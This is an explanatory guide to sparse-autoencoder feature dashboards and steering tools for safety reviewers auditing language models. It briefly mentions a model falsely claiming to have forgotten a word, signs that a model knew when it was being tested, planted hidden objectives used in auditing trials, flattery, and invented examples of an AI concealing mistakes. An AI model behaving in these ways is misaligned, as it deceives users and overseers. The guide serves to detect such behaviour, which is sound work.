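# Interactive Dashboards for Inspecting and Adjusting Neural Network Features in Safety Review

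## What a feature dashboard shows and what a safety reviewer asks of it

A feature dashboard is an interactive page, usually in a web browser, that shows when one internal feature of a neural network is active, the feature's label, and how the network's output changes when a user adjusts the feature's strength. Researchers first built such pages for language models to check their own work. A safety reviewer, who advises on whether a model is fit for release, uses the same page more narrowly, to find out whether the model has some harmful tendency that talking to it has not revealed.

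### Weights, activations and the residual stream

A language model processes text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and repeatedly predicts the next one. Its weights are the numbers set during training that determine what it computes, and they stay the same from one input to the next. Its activations are the numbers it computes while processing a particular input, and they change from token to token. A dashboard mostly displays activations. A reviewer who changes activations affects only the current run, whereas a change to the weights affects every later input until someone reverses it.

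Almost all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. Every layer reads from and adds to the residual stream, a running vector at each token. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) describes how this vector is built up. It starts as an encoding of the token and its position, and each component then computes a result from it and adds that result back. Attention heads also use the vectors of earlier tokens, while the other main component, the MLP block, works on one token at a time. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A token with a higher logit is more likely to come next.

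Every component adds to the same vector, so the output of an early layer can reach a much later one directly. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) therefore describes the residual stream as a communication channel that all the components share. This is convenient for a reviewer because the stream at one layer holds the sum of everything the earlier layers have added.

### Why single neurons are hard to label

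Interpreting a vector of activations one entry at a time mostly fails. In an MLP block, each entry is the output of one neuron, which one could try to name from the texts on which it is most active. But *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a study from the AI company Anthropic, describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

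Their explanation is superposition. A network has more things to represent than it has neurons, so it gives each thing its own combination of neurons, which works because only a few of them are present in any one piece of text. On this view the unit to look for is the feature, a direction in activation space (where each point is an activation vector) that researchers think stands for something a person can name. One feature in the same small model was active on Arabic script and drew noticeably on at least 27 neurons. When the team searched every neuron's top 20 examples for Arabic, they found only one example, in one neuron. Someone inspecting the model neuron by neuron would have concluded that it had nothing on Arabic.

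Bricken and colleagues tried to train a model with one meaning per neuron and gave up. A small calculation shows why. Suppose a text contains exactly one of four equally likely features, each followed by a different next token, and the model has a single on-off neuron. If the neuron switches on for only one feature, the average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it switches on for two, the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training lowers prediction loss, so it favors the neuron that responds to two features.

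### From an activation vector to a short list

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that researchers train to rewrite activations as a few active features out of many thousands. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, give the version that Anthropic applied to its Claude 3 Sonnet model. The encoder takes the activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ and computes a strength for each feature $i$:

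$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\mathbf{W}^{enc}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + b^{enc}_i\right)$$

ReLU replaces any negative number with zero, so most features come out as exactly zero, that is, inactive. The decoder then rebuilds the vector from the features that remain. Each has a direction $\mathbf{W}^{dec}_i$, and the rebuilt vector is the weighted sum of those directions plus a constant:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b}^{dec} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{W}^{dec}_i$$

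Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to make the following quantity small, on average over a great many activation vectors:

$$\|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + \lambda\sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\|\mathbf{W}^{dec}_i\|_2$$

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. The right-hand term adds a penalty for each unit of feature activity, and $\lambda$ sets the size of that penalty. The penalty multiplies each feature's strength by the length of its direction because training could otherwise lower the penalty by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions, without reducing the number of active features.

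A made-up two-dimensional example shows how the terms trade off. Suppose the vector is (3, 4), the constant is zero, and there are three directions of length 1: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Adding 3 units of (1, 0) to 4 units of (0, 1) rebuilds the vector exactly, and so does using 5 units of (0.6, 0.8) alone. The penalty is 7λ for the pair and 5λ for the single feature, so training moves towards the single feature. The penalty also reduces accuracy. With λ = 1, the total for that feature is lowest at a strength of 4.5 instead of 5, and the rebuilt vector is (2.7, 3.6), slightly shorter than the original. A higher λ gives shorter lists that are easier to read, but a less accurate copy of what the model computed.

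Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with about 1, 4 and 34 million features on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 features were active at a token, few enough for a person to read through. The SAEs' reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, so any dashboard page built on these SAEs may miss up to 35% of it. In the earlier small model, Bricken and colleagues replaced the MLP activations with the SAE's reconstruction and measured how well the model still predicted text. The reconstruction preserved 79% of the MLP block's contribution to prediction with 4,096 features and 94.5% with 131,072.

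### The parts of the screen

Neuronpedia, an open-source website for exploring the insides of AI models, has a page for each of 131,072 features that an SAE found at layer 9 of Google's Gemma-2-9B-IT. One example is feature 20156, which is for the word "dashboard".

The label, a short description of the feature, appears at the top of the page. Feature 20156 has two labels, "references to a dashboard interface or related components in code" by GPT-4o mini and "dashboard" by Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. According to *SAE Features*, Neuronpedia's guide to these pages, the site passes a feature's top activations to a language model and asks what the feature is about. Such a label is therefore a guess from a small sample and can be wrong. Some labels also carry a score of up to 100, and visitors can vote on labels or add their own.

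The dashboard then lists the output tokens that the feature promotes and suppresses. The software computes these lists by multiplying the feature's direction by the matrix that converts the residual stream into logits. Feature 20156 raises "Dashboard" by 2.17, "dashboards" by 1.60 and "DASH" by 1.23. Its suppressed tokens, which include "Jews" (−0.35) and "wine" (−0.32), have no theme, and the largest suppressed value is about a sixth of the largest promoted one. The list might still alarm a reviewer checking for bias, but Bricken and colleagues found similar scatter around zero in their own features and attributed it to interference between features that share the same neurons. The calculation leaves out every layer between the feature and the output, so in a deep model the lists are only a rough guide to what the feature does.

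The body of the page is text with coloured tokens, where a deeper colour means stronger activity. The passages at the top are the top-activating examples, the texts on which the feature is most strongly active, and labels are usually based on them. For its 2023 pages, Anthropic also deleted the feature from the activations, reran the model, and underlined in blue the tokens that became less likely and in red those that became more likely. A reviewer can also type in a sentence and see which tokens activate the feature. For feature 20156, a sentence about a car's dashboard would be a sensible test, because its two labels differ on whether the feature relates to code.

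A histogram shows how often the feature is active at each strength. This corrects the impression given by the top examples, which show only the strongest activations. For example, Arabic makes up 0.13% of the training tokens and 81% of the tokens on which the Arabic-script feature is active. The Arabic share is only 25% where the feature is barely active, but 98% where its strength is above 5. The page also gives the activation density, the share of all tokens on which the feature is active. For feature 20156 it is 0.003%, or about three in 100,000.

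The last part is the strength control, which is used for steering. Steering means adding a multiple of a feature's direction to the activations while the model runs. The steering strength is that multiple, and a positive value amplifies the feature while a negative value suppresses it. *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Hussein, Raval and colleagues, 2025), a Google explainer, lets readers try this on a feature for cats and compare the model's answers. On Neuronpedia, the user sets the strength along with the usual sampling options and reads the steered reply.

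### Where these pages came from

Browser tools for learning about a network by manipulating it are older than SAEs. *Direct-Manipulation Visualization of Deep Networks* (Smilkov, Carter and colleagues, 2017) described TensorFlow Playground, which displays a tiny network that sorts points on a square. Each unit is drawn as a small heatmap of its response to every point, and the colour and thickness of the lines between units show the weights. On the live page, TensorFlow's *Tinker With a Neural Network Right Here in Your Browser*, the user can click on a weight and edit it. Because the network has only two inputs, one heatmap can show a unit's response across the whole square. A language model can receive far too many different texts to show them all, so a feature dashboard shows only a sample. Smilkov and colleagues wrote for students, and ended by asking whether the same approach could help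 researchers.

In October 2023, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic published a browsable page for every feature from 90 sparse autoencoder (SAE) training runs. Callum McDougall then wrote an open-source copy, sae_vis. *SAE Visualizer* (McDougall, 2024) describes its two views. One starts from a feature and shows the texts that activate it, and the other starts from a prompt and ranks the features active on it. *SAEDashboard* extended that code to produce pages in bulk. Neuronpedia, created by Johnny Lin, began as a site where volunteers wrote explanations for neurons. It later moved to SAE features, used McDougall's code for its dashboards, and now offers a search over more than 50 million entries.

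The strength control became widely known through *Golden Gate Claude*, a version of Claude 3 Sonnet that Anthropic put online for 24 hours in May 2024 with a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge turned up. When a user asked how to spend ten dollars, it suggested driving across the bridge and paying the toll. When it wrote a love story, the story was about a car that longed to cross the bridge on a foggy day. Anthropic stressed that it had not instructed the model to play a part or retrained it. This was good evidence that the feature affected what the model wrote, but weaker evidence of what the feature does in ordinary use, because Anthropic had raised it far above its normal level.

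### The reviewer's three questions

A reviewer who suspects a particular risk has three things to find out, in this order:

1. Is something related to the risk represented inside the model?
2. Does it cause the behaviour?
3. Would the inspection have missed it if it were hidden?

For most risks the answer to question 1 is yes, but a reviewer learns little from it. Templeton and colleagues found features for deception, power-seeking, sycophancy, security holes in code and biological weapons, and any model trained on a wide range of text will have encountered all of these. The team warned that knowing about lies is different from being able to lie, and that both are different from actually lying. A reviewer therefore can't judge a feature labeled "deception" without seeing when it is active. It would be expected to activate on a detective story, but activation on the model's own assurances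 to a user deserves a closer look.

One of the team's own tests illustrates question 2. The researchers asked Claude 3 Sonnet to forget a word, and it claimed to have done so, although a transformer cannot delete text from its context. One of the features active just before the reply was for inner conflicts and dilemmas. When the researchers raised it to twice its highest recorded value, the model gave the word and explained that it could not really forget it. This is causal evidence, which reading top examples cannot provide. However, the effect is not unique to that feature, because raising a different one, for openness and honesty, also produced a truthful answer. The test also doesn't establish that a shortage of either feature caused the original false answer. To find out why a model misbehaves, a reviewer also has to suppress the suspect feature in cases where the misbehaviour occurs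 and check that it stops.

Question 3 is the hardest, and the "forget" test does not help answer it, since the researchers already knew that the reply was false. There are reasons to expect SAEs to miss some concepts. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them in their largest SAE. They also found that rarer concepts need larger SAEs. They would expect to need about a billion working features to capture a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens, and their largest SAE had about 12 million. The SAEs were also not trained on any text in the chat format that people use with the model. A behaviour that depends on a rare trigger phrase could easily have no feature of its own, although several more common features might represent it together. An empty search result is therefore weak evidence of safety. Reviewers can learn how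 weak it is only from trials in which one team plants a behaviour in a model and another team tries to find it without knowing what it is.

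## Choosing a tool and getting the model into it

Before a reviewer can open a feature page, someone has to run the model on software that exposes its activations and train an SAE on them. Both steps take computing power. These requirements usually narrow the choice of tool more than differences between the tools' interfaces do.

### What has to be in place

Outside reviewers cannot get a model's activations through a chat window or a text API, so they need either weights that anyone can download or the developer's cooperation. The 40 models that Neuronpedia listed in October 2026 were all open, such as Google's Gemma 4, Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and none was a Claude, Gemini or GPT-6 model. Developers can inspect their own closed models in-house. For *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI's researchers trained an SAE with about 2.1 million features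 on the middle layer of GPT-4o, whose weights the company has not published.

The SAE also has to match the model and the layer, because its encoder accepts only vectors of one length and its directions describe the activation space of one layer. Most open models have few SAEs to choose from. Lin and Chanin (2026), in *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs*, list 14 SAEs recently added to Neuronpedia, one for each of 14 models. Each covers a single layer near the middle, so it can't capture anything the model computes in its last few layers. Google's Gemma 3 family has much better coverage. Chanin, Hanna and colleagues (2026), in *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight*, count more than 64 million features across 10 Gemma 3 models, including base and chat versions.

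Larger models need more computing power. *vLLM-Lens*, which introduces a tool from the UK AI Security Institute, reports running three lie-detection probes (simple classifiers that read activations) on 371 conversations. This took about two minutes on two GPUs for Gemma 3 27B, and about four and a half minutes on 16 GPUs for Kimi K2.5, which has a trillion parameters. The tool's developers worked at that scale because other researchers had found signs that Kimi K2.5 knew when it was being tested, and had not found them in smaller models. A reviewer who inspects a smaller model to save money may miss that kind of behaviour. Training a new SAE for a model this large takes more work because it first requires collecting activations in bulk. The interpretability company Goodfire collected them for another trillion-parameter model, Kimi K2 Thinking, in one night, but its engineers first had to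 modify an inference server, according to Goodfire's *Interpretability infra at frontier scale*.

### The tools and what they cover

Neuronpedia is the easiest place to start with an open model, because it needs only a web browser. Besides feature pages and steering, it draws circuit graphs, which show how features influence one another and the output on a single prompt. For 37 models, it also offers the attention head browser that Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) developed at Anthropic in *HeadVis*. In Lin and Chanin's example, a text repeats the name of a beetle species, and one head in a small Qwen model attends to the earlier copy to find the next piece of the name. The head browser needs no SAE, so it can cover models that have none. In July 2026, Neuronpedia's *Qwen3.6-27B* page offered attention heads but no SAE features. The site also hosts tools that put activations into words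 without an SAE. One of these is available for 36 models, according to Neuronpedia's *Jacobian Lens* post, and the next section explains how to read its output.

Not every function works for every model on the list. In June 2026 the site ran more than 20 models live. For the others, a visitor can read stored pages but cannot type in a sentence or steer. Neuronpedia's *Gemma-2-9B* page, for example, had two sets of SAEs that June, but live inference was switched off. When the site added Llama 3.3 70B in November 2025, an API request could hold four prompts of at most 256 tokens each (Neuronpedia, *Llama 3.3 70B, Temporal Feature Analysis, Featured Research, gpt-oss-20b*). That is roughly 200 words a prompt, too short for the transcript of an AI agent at work. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) reports that circuit graphs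 that include attention heads are available only for Qwen3-1.7B. It also warns that the site's viewer for a small OpenAI model that writes Python has not been fully validated.

A reviewer with an unreleased model has to work locally. One option is to run a private copy of Neuronpedia, which Johnny Lin made open source in March 2025 (Lin, 2025, *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source*). According to the project's installation instructions, copied in Ecosyste.ms' *neuronpedia*, the database starts empty, so the reviewer has to import or generate the feature pages, and the local setup supports one model at a time. Generating pages for a new SAE takes from 30 minutes to a few hours.

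The other local tools require some programming. SAELens is a Python library for training SAEs and applying them to activations. It can load an SAE from the reviewer's disk and works with any PyTorch model. The newer interp-engine can read and change activations at 34 standard points in a model. *Introducing* (Lin, 2026) describes it as the software behind all of Neuronpedia's live functions. Lin's team has checked the engine's output on more than 50 models, and the engine includes a calculator for choosing a GPU. The UK institute's vLLM-Lens handles larger models but can access only the residual stream.

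Often a reviewer has versions of a model from before and after further training and wants to know what the training changed. *Diffing Toolkit* covers nine methods for this and has a dashboard built in Streamlit, a Python tool for making web pages. The user can try the same prompt and steering vector on both versions. The dashboard can also exaggerate the difference in weights if that difference is a LoRA adapter. Someone has to run the comparisons first, because the dashboard only displays finished results.

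Anyone with a browser can use a custom demonstration, but each one does only one thing. The Assistant Axis page on Neuronpedia shows replies from Llama 70B next to replies from the same model with a limit on how far its activations may drift from its usual assistant character. Ramp Labs' *How we built Steer, our interpretability playground* describes a site where a user names a concept and chats with a version of Gemma 3 27B steered towards it. The site finds the steering direction without an SAE. It takes about 70 pairs of sentences that differ only in topic, subtracts the activations for one sentence in each pair from those for the other, and averages the differences. This avoids the need for a matching SAE, but the user has to name the concept in advance, so the site cannot reveal a tendency that nobody thought of. The user also has only three strength settings, which the builders chose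 after finding that settings tuned for a Qwen model were far too strong for Gemma.

| Tool | What the user can change | Models | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia (hosted) | Prompt, feature strength, nodes in some circuit graphs | 40 open models, more than 20 with live inference | A browser, or the API within its limits |
| SAELens (local) | Feature strengths, through code | Any PyTorch model with a matching SAE | Python and a computer that can run the model |
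| interp-engine (local) | Activations at 34 points | More than 50 checked | Python and GPUs |
| *vLLM-Lens* (local) | The residual stream | Open models up to a trillion parameters | One GPU to several machines of four |
| *Diffing Toolkit* (local) | Prompt, steering, size of a LoRA weight difference | Pairs of related models | Both versions, and finished comparison runs |
| Ramp Labs' Steer (demonstration) | Concept and one of three strengths | Gemma 3 27B | A browser |

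### When the SAE comes from the base model

Developers first train a base model to predict text and then train it further to answer users. Reviewers care about the chat version, but many SAEs are trained on the base model. For its GPT-4o study, OpenAI trained the SAE on the base model with pretraining documents and then applied it to chat conversations with the later versions.

Whether an SAE trained on a base model works on the chat version depends on the model. *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models* replaced a chat model's activations with an SAE's reconstruction and measured how much worse the model became at predicting text. On the chat version of Mistral-7B, the base SAE raised the loss by 0.10 and an SAE trained on the chat model raised it by 0.08. The gap in reconstruction was wider, with the base SAE accounting for 60.9% of the variance and the chat SAE for 69.2%. On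 the first version of Gemma 2B, the transfer failed. A separate study, *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer*, also found clear degradation on Gemma 2B and acceptable results on Mistral-7B, but it notes that some individual features may carry over even where the SAE as a whole does badly.

The Mistral figures leave out tokens with unusually large activations, such as the marker that opens every text, because transfer failed on them and the errors spread to later tokens. These tokens made up less than 1% of the total. Their exclusion matters in a safety review because chat models rely on special tokens. *What we learned trying to diff base and chat models* found that the markers separating one speaker's turn from another's become important during chat training. An SAE trained on ordinary documents will have seen hardly any of these markers.

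A made-up example shows why a reviewer might not notice. Suppose a base SAE has learned the directions (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and chat training added a new direction, (0, 0, 1). The chat model produces the activation vector (3, 4, 2). The SAE shows two active features, at strengths 3 and 4, and omits the third number. The squared length of the vector is 9 + 16 + 4 = 29, and the SAE misses 4 of it, or about 14%. That would be a good reconstruction by current standards, but the missing part is the only thing that chat training added, and the page would not show it.

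A reviewer can check for this problem by measuring the reconstruction error on chat transcripts from the model under review, reporting it separately for the markers between turns. If the error is much higher there than on base-model text, the reviewer needs a different SAE. Gemma Scope 2, the set behind the Gemma 3 pages, includes SAEs for the chat versions, and Goodfire trained its SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B on chat data.

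### Feature atlases for models without an SAE

Labelling features is expensive, and researchers normally start again for each new model. They cannot simply match a new SAE's features to those of an old one, because separately trained SAEs learn mostly different features, even when only the random seed differs. A feature atlas is an attempt to do the labelling once, using a set of labelled features that several models share and to which researchers can attach a new model.

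Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, train one atlas on a panel of $k$ models. Its encoder $E$ reads the activations $\mathbf{h}_1,\dots,\mathbf{h}_k$ of all the panel models on the same text $x$ and produces one short list of active features, $\mathbf{z}(x)$. To attach a new model, they freeze the encoder and fit only a matrix $D_\star$ that predicts the new model's activations $\mathbf{h}_\star$ from that list. What the prediction misses is the residual $\mathbf{r}_\star$:

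$$\mathbf{z}(x) = E\big(\mathbf{h}_1(x),\dots,\mathbf{h}_k(x)\big), \qquad \mathbf{r}_\star(x) = \mathbf{h}_\star(x) - D_\star\,\mathbf{z}(x)$$

The panel models alone determine the list of active features. The atlas can therefore show how strongly the new model uses a familiar feature, but anything specific to the new model ends up in the residual. Wu and Che train a small separate SAE on the residual and treat its features as candidates for inspection. These features start without labels, so some of the labelling work remains.

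The residual was large. With four panel models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, the atlas explained about 41% of the variance in Mistral's activations and 27% in Qwen's. With Qwen in the panel, its figure was 47%. Most of what a new model computes would therefore fall outside the labelled part.

Wu and Che then planted three odd objectives in Mistral and Qwen, one of which was to promote a fictional dessert brand. With the residual SAE, a feature for the planted objective ranked first in all six runs. On Mistral, the best match ranked twelfth with an ordinary SAE and ninth with a dictionary trained jointly on two models. The ranking compared transcripts that displayed the objective with transcripts that did not, so a reviewer who did not already suspect an objective would have a harder job. The method also treats whatever the panel models share as normal, so if they all flatter their users,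 flattery will not appear in the residual.

Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026), in *SharedSAE*, avoid having to run the panel during a review. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but all of them use the same numbered list of features. During training the models vote on which features count as active. If $\mathbf{a}_m$ is the vector of feature strengths that model $m$'s encoder produces, the system keeps the $k$ features with the highest totals in

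$$\sum_{m=1}^{N}\frac{\mathbf{a}_m}{\|\mathbf{a}_m\|}$$

Dividing by the length $\|\mathbf{a}_m\|$ stops a model with large activations from dominating the choice of features. Suppose model A gives three features strengths of 30, 20 and 0, and model B gives them 0, 1 and 2. The raw totals are 30, 21 and 2, so the first feature ranks highest. After the division, the totals are about 0.83, 1.00 and 0.89, and the second feature, the only one active in both models, ranks highest. Half the time during training, the system selects features using only one randomly chosen model, which prepares it for a review in which only one model is running.

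The shared dictionary retained 96.6% of the variance that separate SAEs explained on four models of about a billion parameters each. Researchers can add a fifth model by training its encoder and decoder while keeping the features and labels fixed. The evidence on the labels is weaker, because Ognev and colleagues kept only those that passed a clarity threshold. Among these, the shared labels scored about as well as labels written for each model separately.

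*One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) tests whether feature numbers keep their meaning when a new model is added. The researchers translated four models' activations into a common space, trained one SAE there with 32 active features per token, and later added OLMo. On the same text, the overlap between OLMo's active features and another model's was about 0.61, measured as the number of features active in both divided by the number active in either. The original four models had the same overlap with one another. At that overlap, about a quarter of the 32 active features would differ between two models. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (Chen, Merullo and colleagues, 2025) uses less compute by moving an SAE from a small model to a larger one with a simple linear map.

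So far these methods save work mainly on features that many models share. To look for a tendency specific to one model, a reviewer still needs an SAE trained on that model or on its residual.

### Pinned versions and local copies

Reviewers may need to repeat an audit months later, when someone disputes the finding or the developer wants to check a fix. By then, a hosted tool may have changed or been shut down. In 2024 Goodfire released a public interface for exploring and steering Llama 3 8B, introduced in *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*, and then an API for Llama 3.3 70B. In February 2026 the company posted a notice that it had deprecated both. Anyone whose audit relied on a setting in that API could no longer repeat it there.

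The SAEs remained available because Goodfire had published them. *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B* (January 2025) covers layer 50 of the 70B model and layer 19 of the 8B model. Neuronpedia added steering with the 70B SAE in November 2025, and its *Llama3.3-70B-IT* page still listed the SAE after Goodfire's API closed. A reviewer can therefore repeat the basic steering, but AutoSteer, which automatically picked features to produce a requested behaviour, was part of the API that closed.

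Another drawback of Goodfire's service for safety work was that the company had removed harmful features, most of them relating to graphic descriptions of crime, according to its *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B*. About 3.5% of the features in the 70B SAE and 30% of those in the Llama 3.1 8B SAE were missing, counting both the removed features and those that never became active. Safety researchers could ask for the full set. Anyone who searched the public version for violent content might have found little because Goodfire had removed the relevant features.

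Labels also change. In November 2025, Neuronpedia rewrote many labels for Gemma 2 features using a new prompt and newer labelling models. These included labels for layer 9 of Gemma-2-9B-IT, the source of the "dashboard" feature described earlier, which probably explains why that feature has labels from two different models. A reviewer who cites a feature only by its label may later find a different label on its page.

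The text sample used to build a page also affects what the page can show. One Neuronpedia page, for a Gemma 3 27B feature labelled "the concept of drift", uses 238,145 prompts of 512 tokens, or about 122 million tokens, from collections of chat conversations. Another, for a Llama 3.1 8B feature, uses 24,576 prompts of 128 tokens, or about 3 million tokens. A feature that is active once in 10 million tokens would appear about 12 times in the larger sample and most likely not at all in the smaller one. Both pages list the labelling model and the sample size, and the Gemma page also lists the exact SAE file.

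The safest course is to download all of this when the review begins. Neuronpedia offers its top activations, labels and other data as files, and Lin and Chanin (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders*, ask users to download those files instead of calling the API for each feature. The reviewer also needs copies of the model weights and the SAE, and a record of the software versions. SAELens changed how it loads SAEs in version 6, so older scripts may need editing. Anthropic's *headvis*, the published code for the attention-head browser, carries a notice that it is unmaintained, but Neuronpedia keeps its own version running.

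Neuronpedia was active in late 2026. Its blog, *The Residual Stream*, announced an improved Jacobian lens on 15 October, along with an interface experiment from the MIT Media Lab. But active development also changes the software, and different software can give different numbers for the same model. Lin's team compared interp-engine with other engines and found that several produced incorrect outputs. A reviewer should reproduce a surprising activation in a second engine before relying on it.

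## Reading a feature's page and checking its label

Once the model is running with a matching SAE, a reviewer has to pick the few features worth reading from tens of thousands. It takes longer to check whether each one's label describes what the feature responds to.

### Finding candidate features

The quickest method is to search the labels. Neuronpedia uses a language model to turn the search phrase and every label into vectors, which are similar when the meanings are similar. It then ranks the labels by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Yan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts*, built a tool that uses this search and keeps labels with a similarity above 0.5. When they searched for "fox" in Google's Gemma 2 2B, they found features for Fox News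 in layer after layer.

Ambiguous words cause the same trouble. *ConceptViz* (Li, Wen et al., 2025) gives the example of "interest", which could mean a bank rate, a hobby or attention. In the tool, users can refine the query on one screen and compare it with the SAEs at all 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B on another, then pick the layer where the concept is clearest. Choosing a layer narrows the search, since the 26 SAEs have about 426,000 features in total.

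Label search misses any feature with a wrong label, and it finds only what the reviewer thought to look for. The reviewer can avoid both problems by running a transcript through the model and listing the active features, but the list is too long to read. At 300 active features per token, roughly the upper limit for the Claude 3 Sonnet SAEs, a 1,000-token transcript gives 300,000 entries. Many of these concern syntax or particular words, according to Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026).

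The same post tests a way to shorten the list. Researchers averaged the residual stream over all the tokens in a conversation turn and trained an SAE on the averages, which gives each turn a single list of features. In one test, a small Qwen model was asked for the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it, and the recorded answer was 95 (the correct answer is 88). The strongest features in an ordinary SAE were for digits and arithmetic, while the strongest in the turn-averaged SAE was for wrong answers to number puzzles. Claude Sonnet 4.6, acting as judge, preferred the turn-averaged list as a description of a turn 77% of the time. But because averaging loses detail, it could pick the right turn out of ten from that list only 74% of the time, compared with 95% from the ordinary list.

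A reviewer with a particular risk in mind can compare risky prompts with harmless ones that match them in length, topic and style. For each feature $i$, the score is the difference between its average strength on the two sets:

$$d_i = \overline{f_i}^{\,\text{risky}} - \overline{f_i}^{\,\text{harmless}}$$

Suppose one feature averages 6.0 on the risky prompts and 5.8 on the harmless ones, while another averages 1.5 and 0.1. The second is much weaker overall but ranks higher because its averages differ by 1.4, compared with 0.2 for the first. Anthropic used contrasting prompts this way when it assessed Claude Opus 4.6. The method depends on how well the two sets of prompts are matched. If the risky prompts all mention chemicals and the harmless ones don't, chemistry features will top the list. With so many features, some will also differ by chance, so a high rank is only a reason to open the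 feature's page.

Concept maps help when the reviewer has no search phrase or prompts. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (Marcílio-Jr and Eler, 2026) presents Concept Explorer, which lays out 36,864 features from the small open model SmolLM2 on a map with several levels of zoom. Rare features tend to appear as small or isolated points. Marcílio-Jr and Eler zoomed in on a cluster about punctuation, for example, and found a feature for dashes and list markers.

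The map positions features by the text of their labels, so a feature with a wrong label ends up in the wrong place. Flattening thousands of dimensions into two also distorts distances. Yan and colleagues found two features for music albums that were nearest neighbours in the original space but not on the flat map. A reviewer should therefore check the actual similarity of two features before relying on how close they look on the map.

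### Reading weak activations as well as strong ones

The examples at the top of a feature's page are the most likely to fit its label, because someone wrote the label from them. They can therefore make the label look more accurate than it is. Suppose a feature is active on 10,000 tokens and its label is "concealing a mistake". If 95 of the 100 strongest activations fit the label but only 30% of the other 9,900 do, then 95 + 2,970 = 3,065 fit in total, or about 31%. A reviewer who read only the top 100 would estimate 95%.

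Weak activations change the residual stream less, so a reviewer might weight activations by their strength. Suppose the top 100 have an average strength of 20 and the rest an average of 2. The total strength is then 2,000 + 19,800 = 21,800, of which 1,900 + 5,940 = 7,840, still only 36%, falls on tokens that fit the label.

A reviewer can discover this without reading all 10,000 passages. If they draw 50 at random from below the top 100 and 15 fit the label, the estimate is 30%, with a standard error of √(0.3 × 0.7 / 50), or about 6.5 percentage points. The true share is probably between 17% and 43%, which is low enough to reject the label as it stands. Neuronpedia supplies sample passages from several bands of activation strength, but the bands hold very different numbers of tokens, so the reviewer has to weight each band's result by its share of tokens in the histogram to get an overall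 figure.

A feature like this can still be useful if its label holds above some activation strength, as it did for the Arabic-script feature above 5. The reviewer can ignore weaker activations and state the cutoff in the report, but will then miss cases where the concept is only weakly present.

### Testing the label on new text

Sampled passages show where a feature is active. They can't show where it should have been active and wasn't, so the reviewer also has to write new sentences. Each should change one thing, so that the result separates the label from a rival explanation. For the invented feature above, the tests might look like this:

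| Test sentence | What the result would suggest |
|---|---|
| "I deleted the failed test so my manager wouldn't see it." | If the feature is inactive, the label is wrong or too broad |
| "I deleted the old test because we no longer need it." | If it is active, the feature may be about deleting tests |
| "She hid the broken vase before her mother got home." | If it is inactive, the feature may be limited to software or office work |
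| "Il a caché son erreur à son patron." (He hid his mistake from his boss.) | If it is inactive, the feature may be limited to English |
| "The article argued that hiding mistakes destroys trust." | If it is active, the feature covers discussion of concealment as well as acts of it |

The last row matters most for a safety finding, since a model can discuss concealment without concealing anything. Checking which token activates the feature also helps. If the feature activates most strongly on "deleted" in the first two sentences, it probably has nothing to do with motives.

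When the expected feature stays inactive, ConceptViz recommends others with similar activation patterns. This is a quick way to find out whether a different feature or several features represent the concept.

### How automatic labels are written and scored

Neuronpedia's automatic labels are guesses based on a feature's top activations. For the Gemma 2 features, those activations came from 36,864 passages of 128 tokens each, according to Li and colleagues.

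Marcílio-Jr and Eler print the prompt they used to have GPT-5 mini label SmolLM2's features. It contains the 16 passages on which a feature is most active, with double angle brackets around the active token, and an instruction to write a short description. It includes no weak activations and no passages on which the feature is inactive, so GPT-5 mini has no examples showing where the pattern stops. One of the resulting labels describes interface and command words "highlighted with double-angle-bracket markup". The mention of markup probably comes from the brackets added in the prompt.

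Lin and Chanin write that the label also depends on the wording of the prompt, the data it includes and how long the labelling model may reason.

The usual way to score a label is to test how well it predicts the feature's behaviour. A second language model receives the label and a mixed set of passages, and picks out those that activate the feature. If it correctly classifies 9 of 10 active passages and 8 of 10 inactive ones, the label scores 17 out of 20, or 85%. In an older version, the second model predicts the feature's activation strength at every token, and the score is the correlation between predicted and actual strengths.

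A poor label can still get a high score. If the active passages in the test come from the top of the range, the test overlooks the same weaker activations as the label. A high score can also be misleading when the feature is rare. Suppose a label gives the right answer for 90% of active passages and 90% of inactive ones, and the feature is active in one passage per thousand. In a million passages, the label would match 900 of the 1,000 active ones but also 99,900 inactive ones, so fewer than 1 in 100 matching passages would activate the feature. The label "medical advice" could score 90% in this way for a feature that responds only to aspirin doses.

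### Splitting, absorption and what the SAE leaves out

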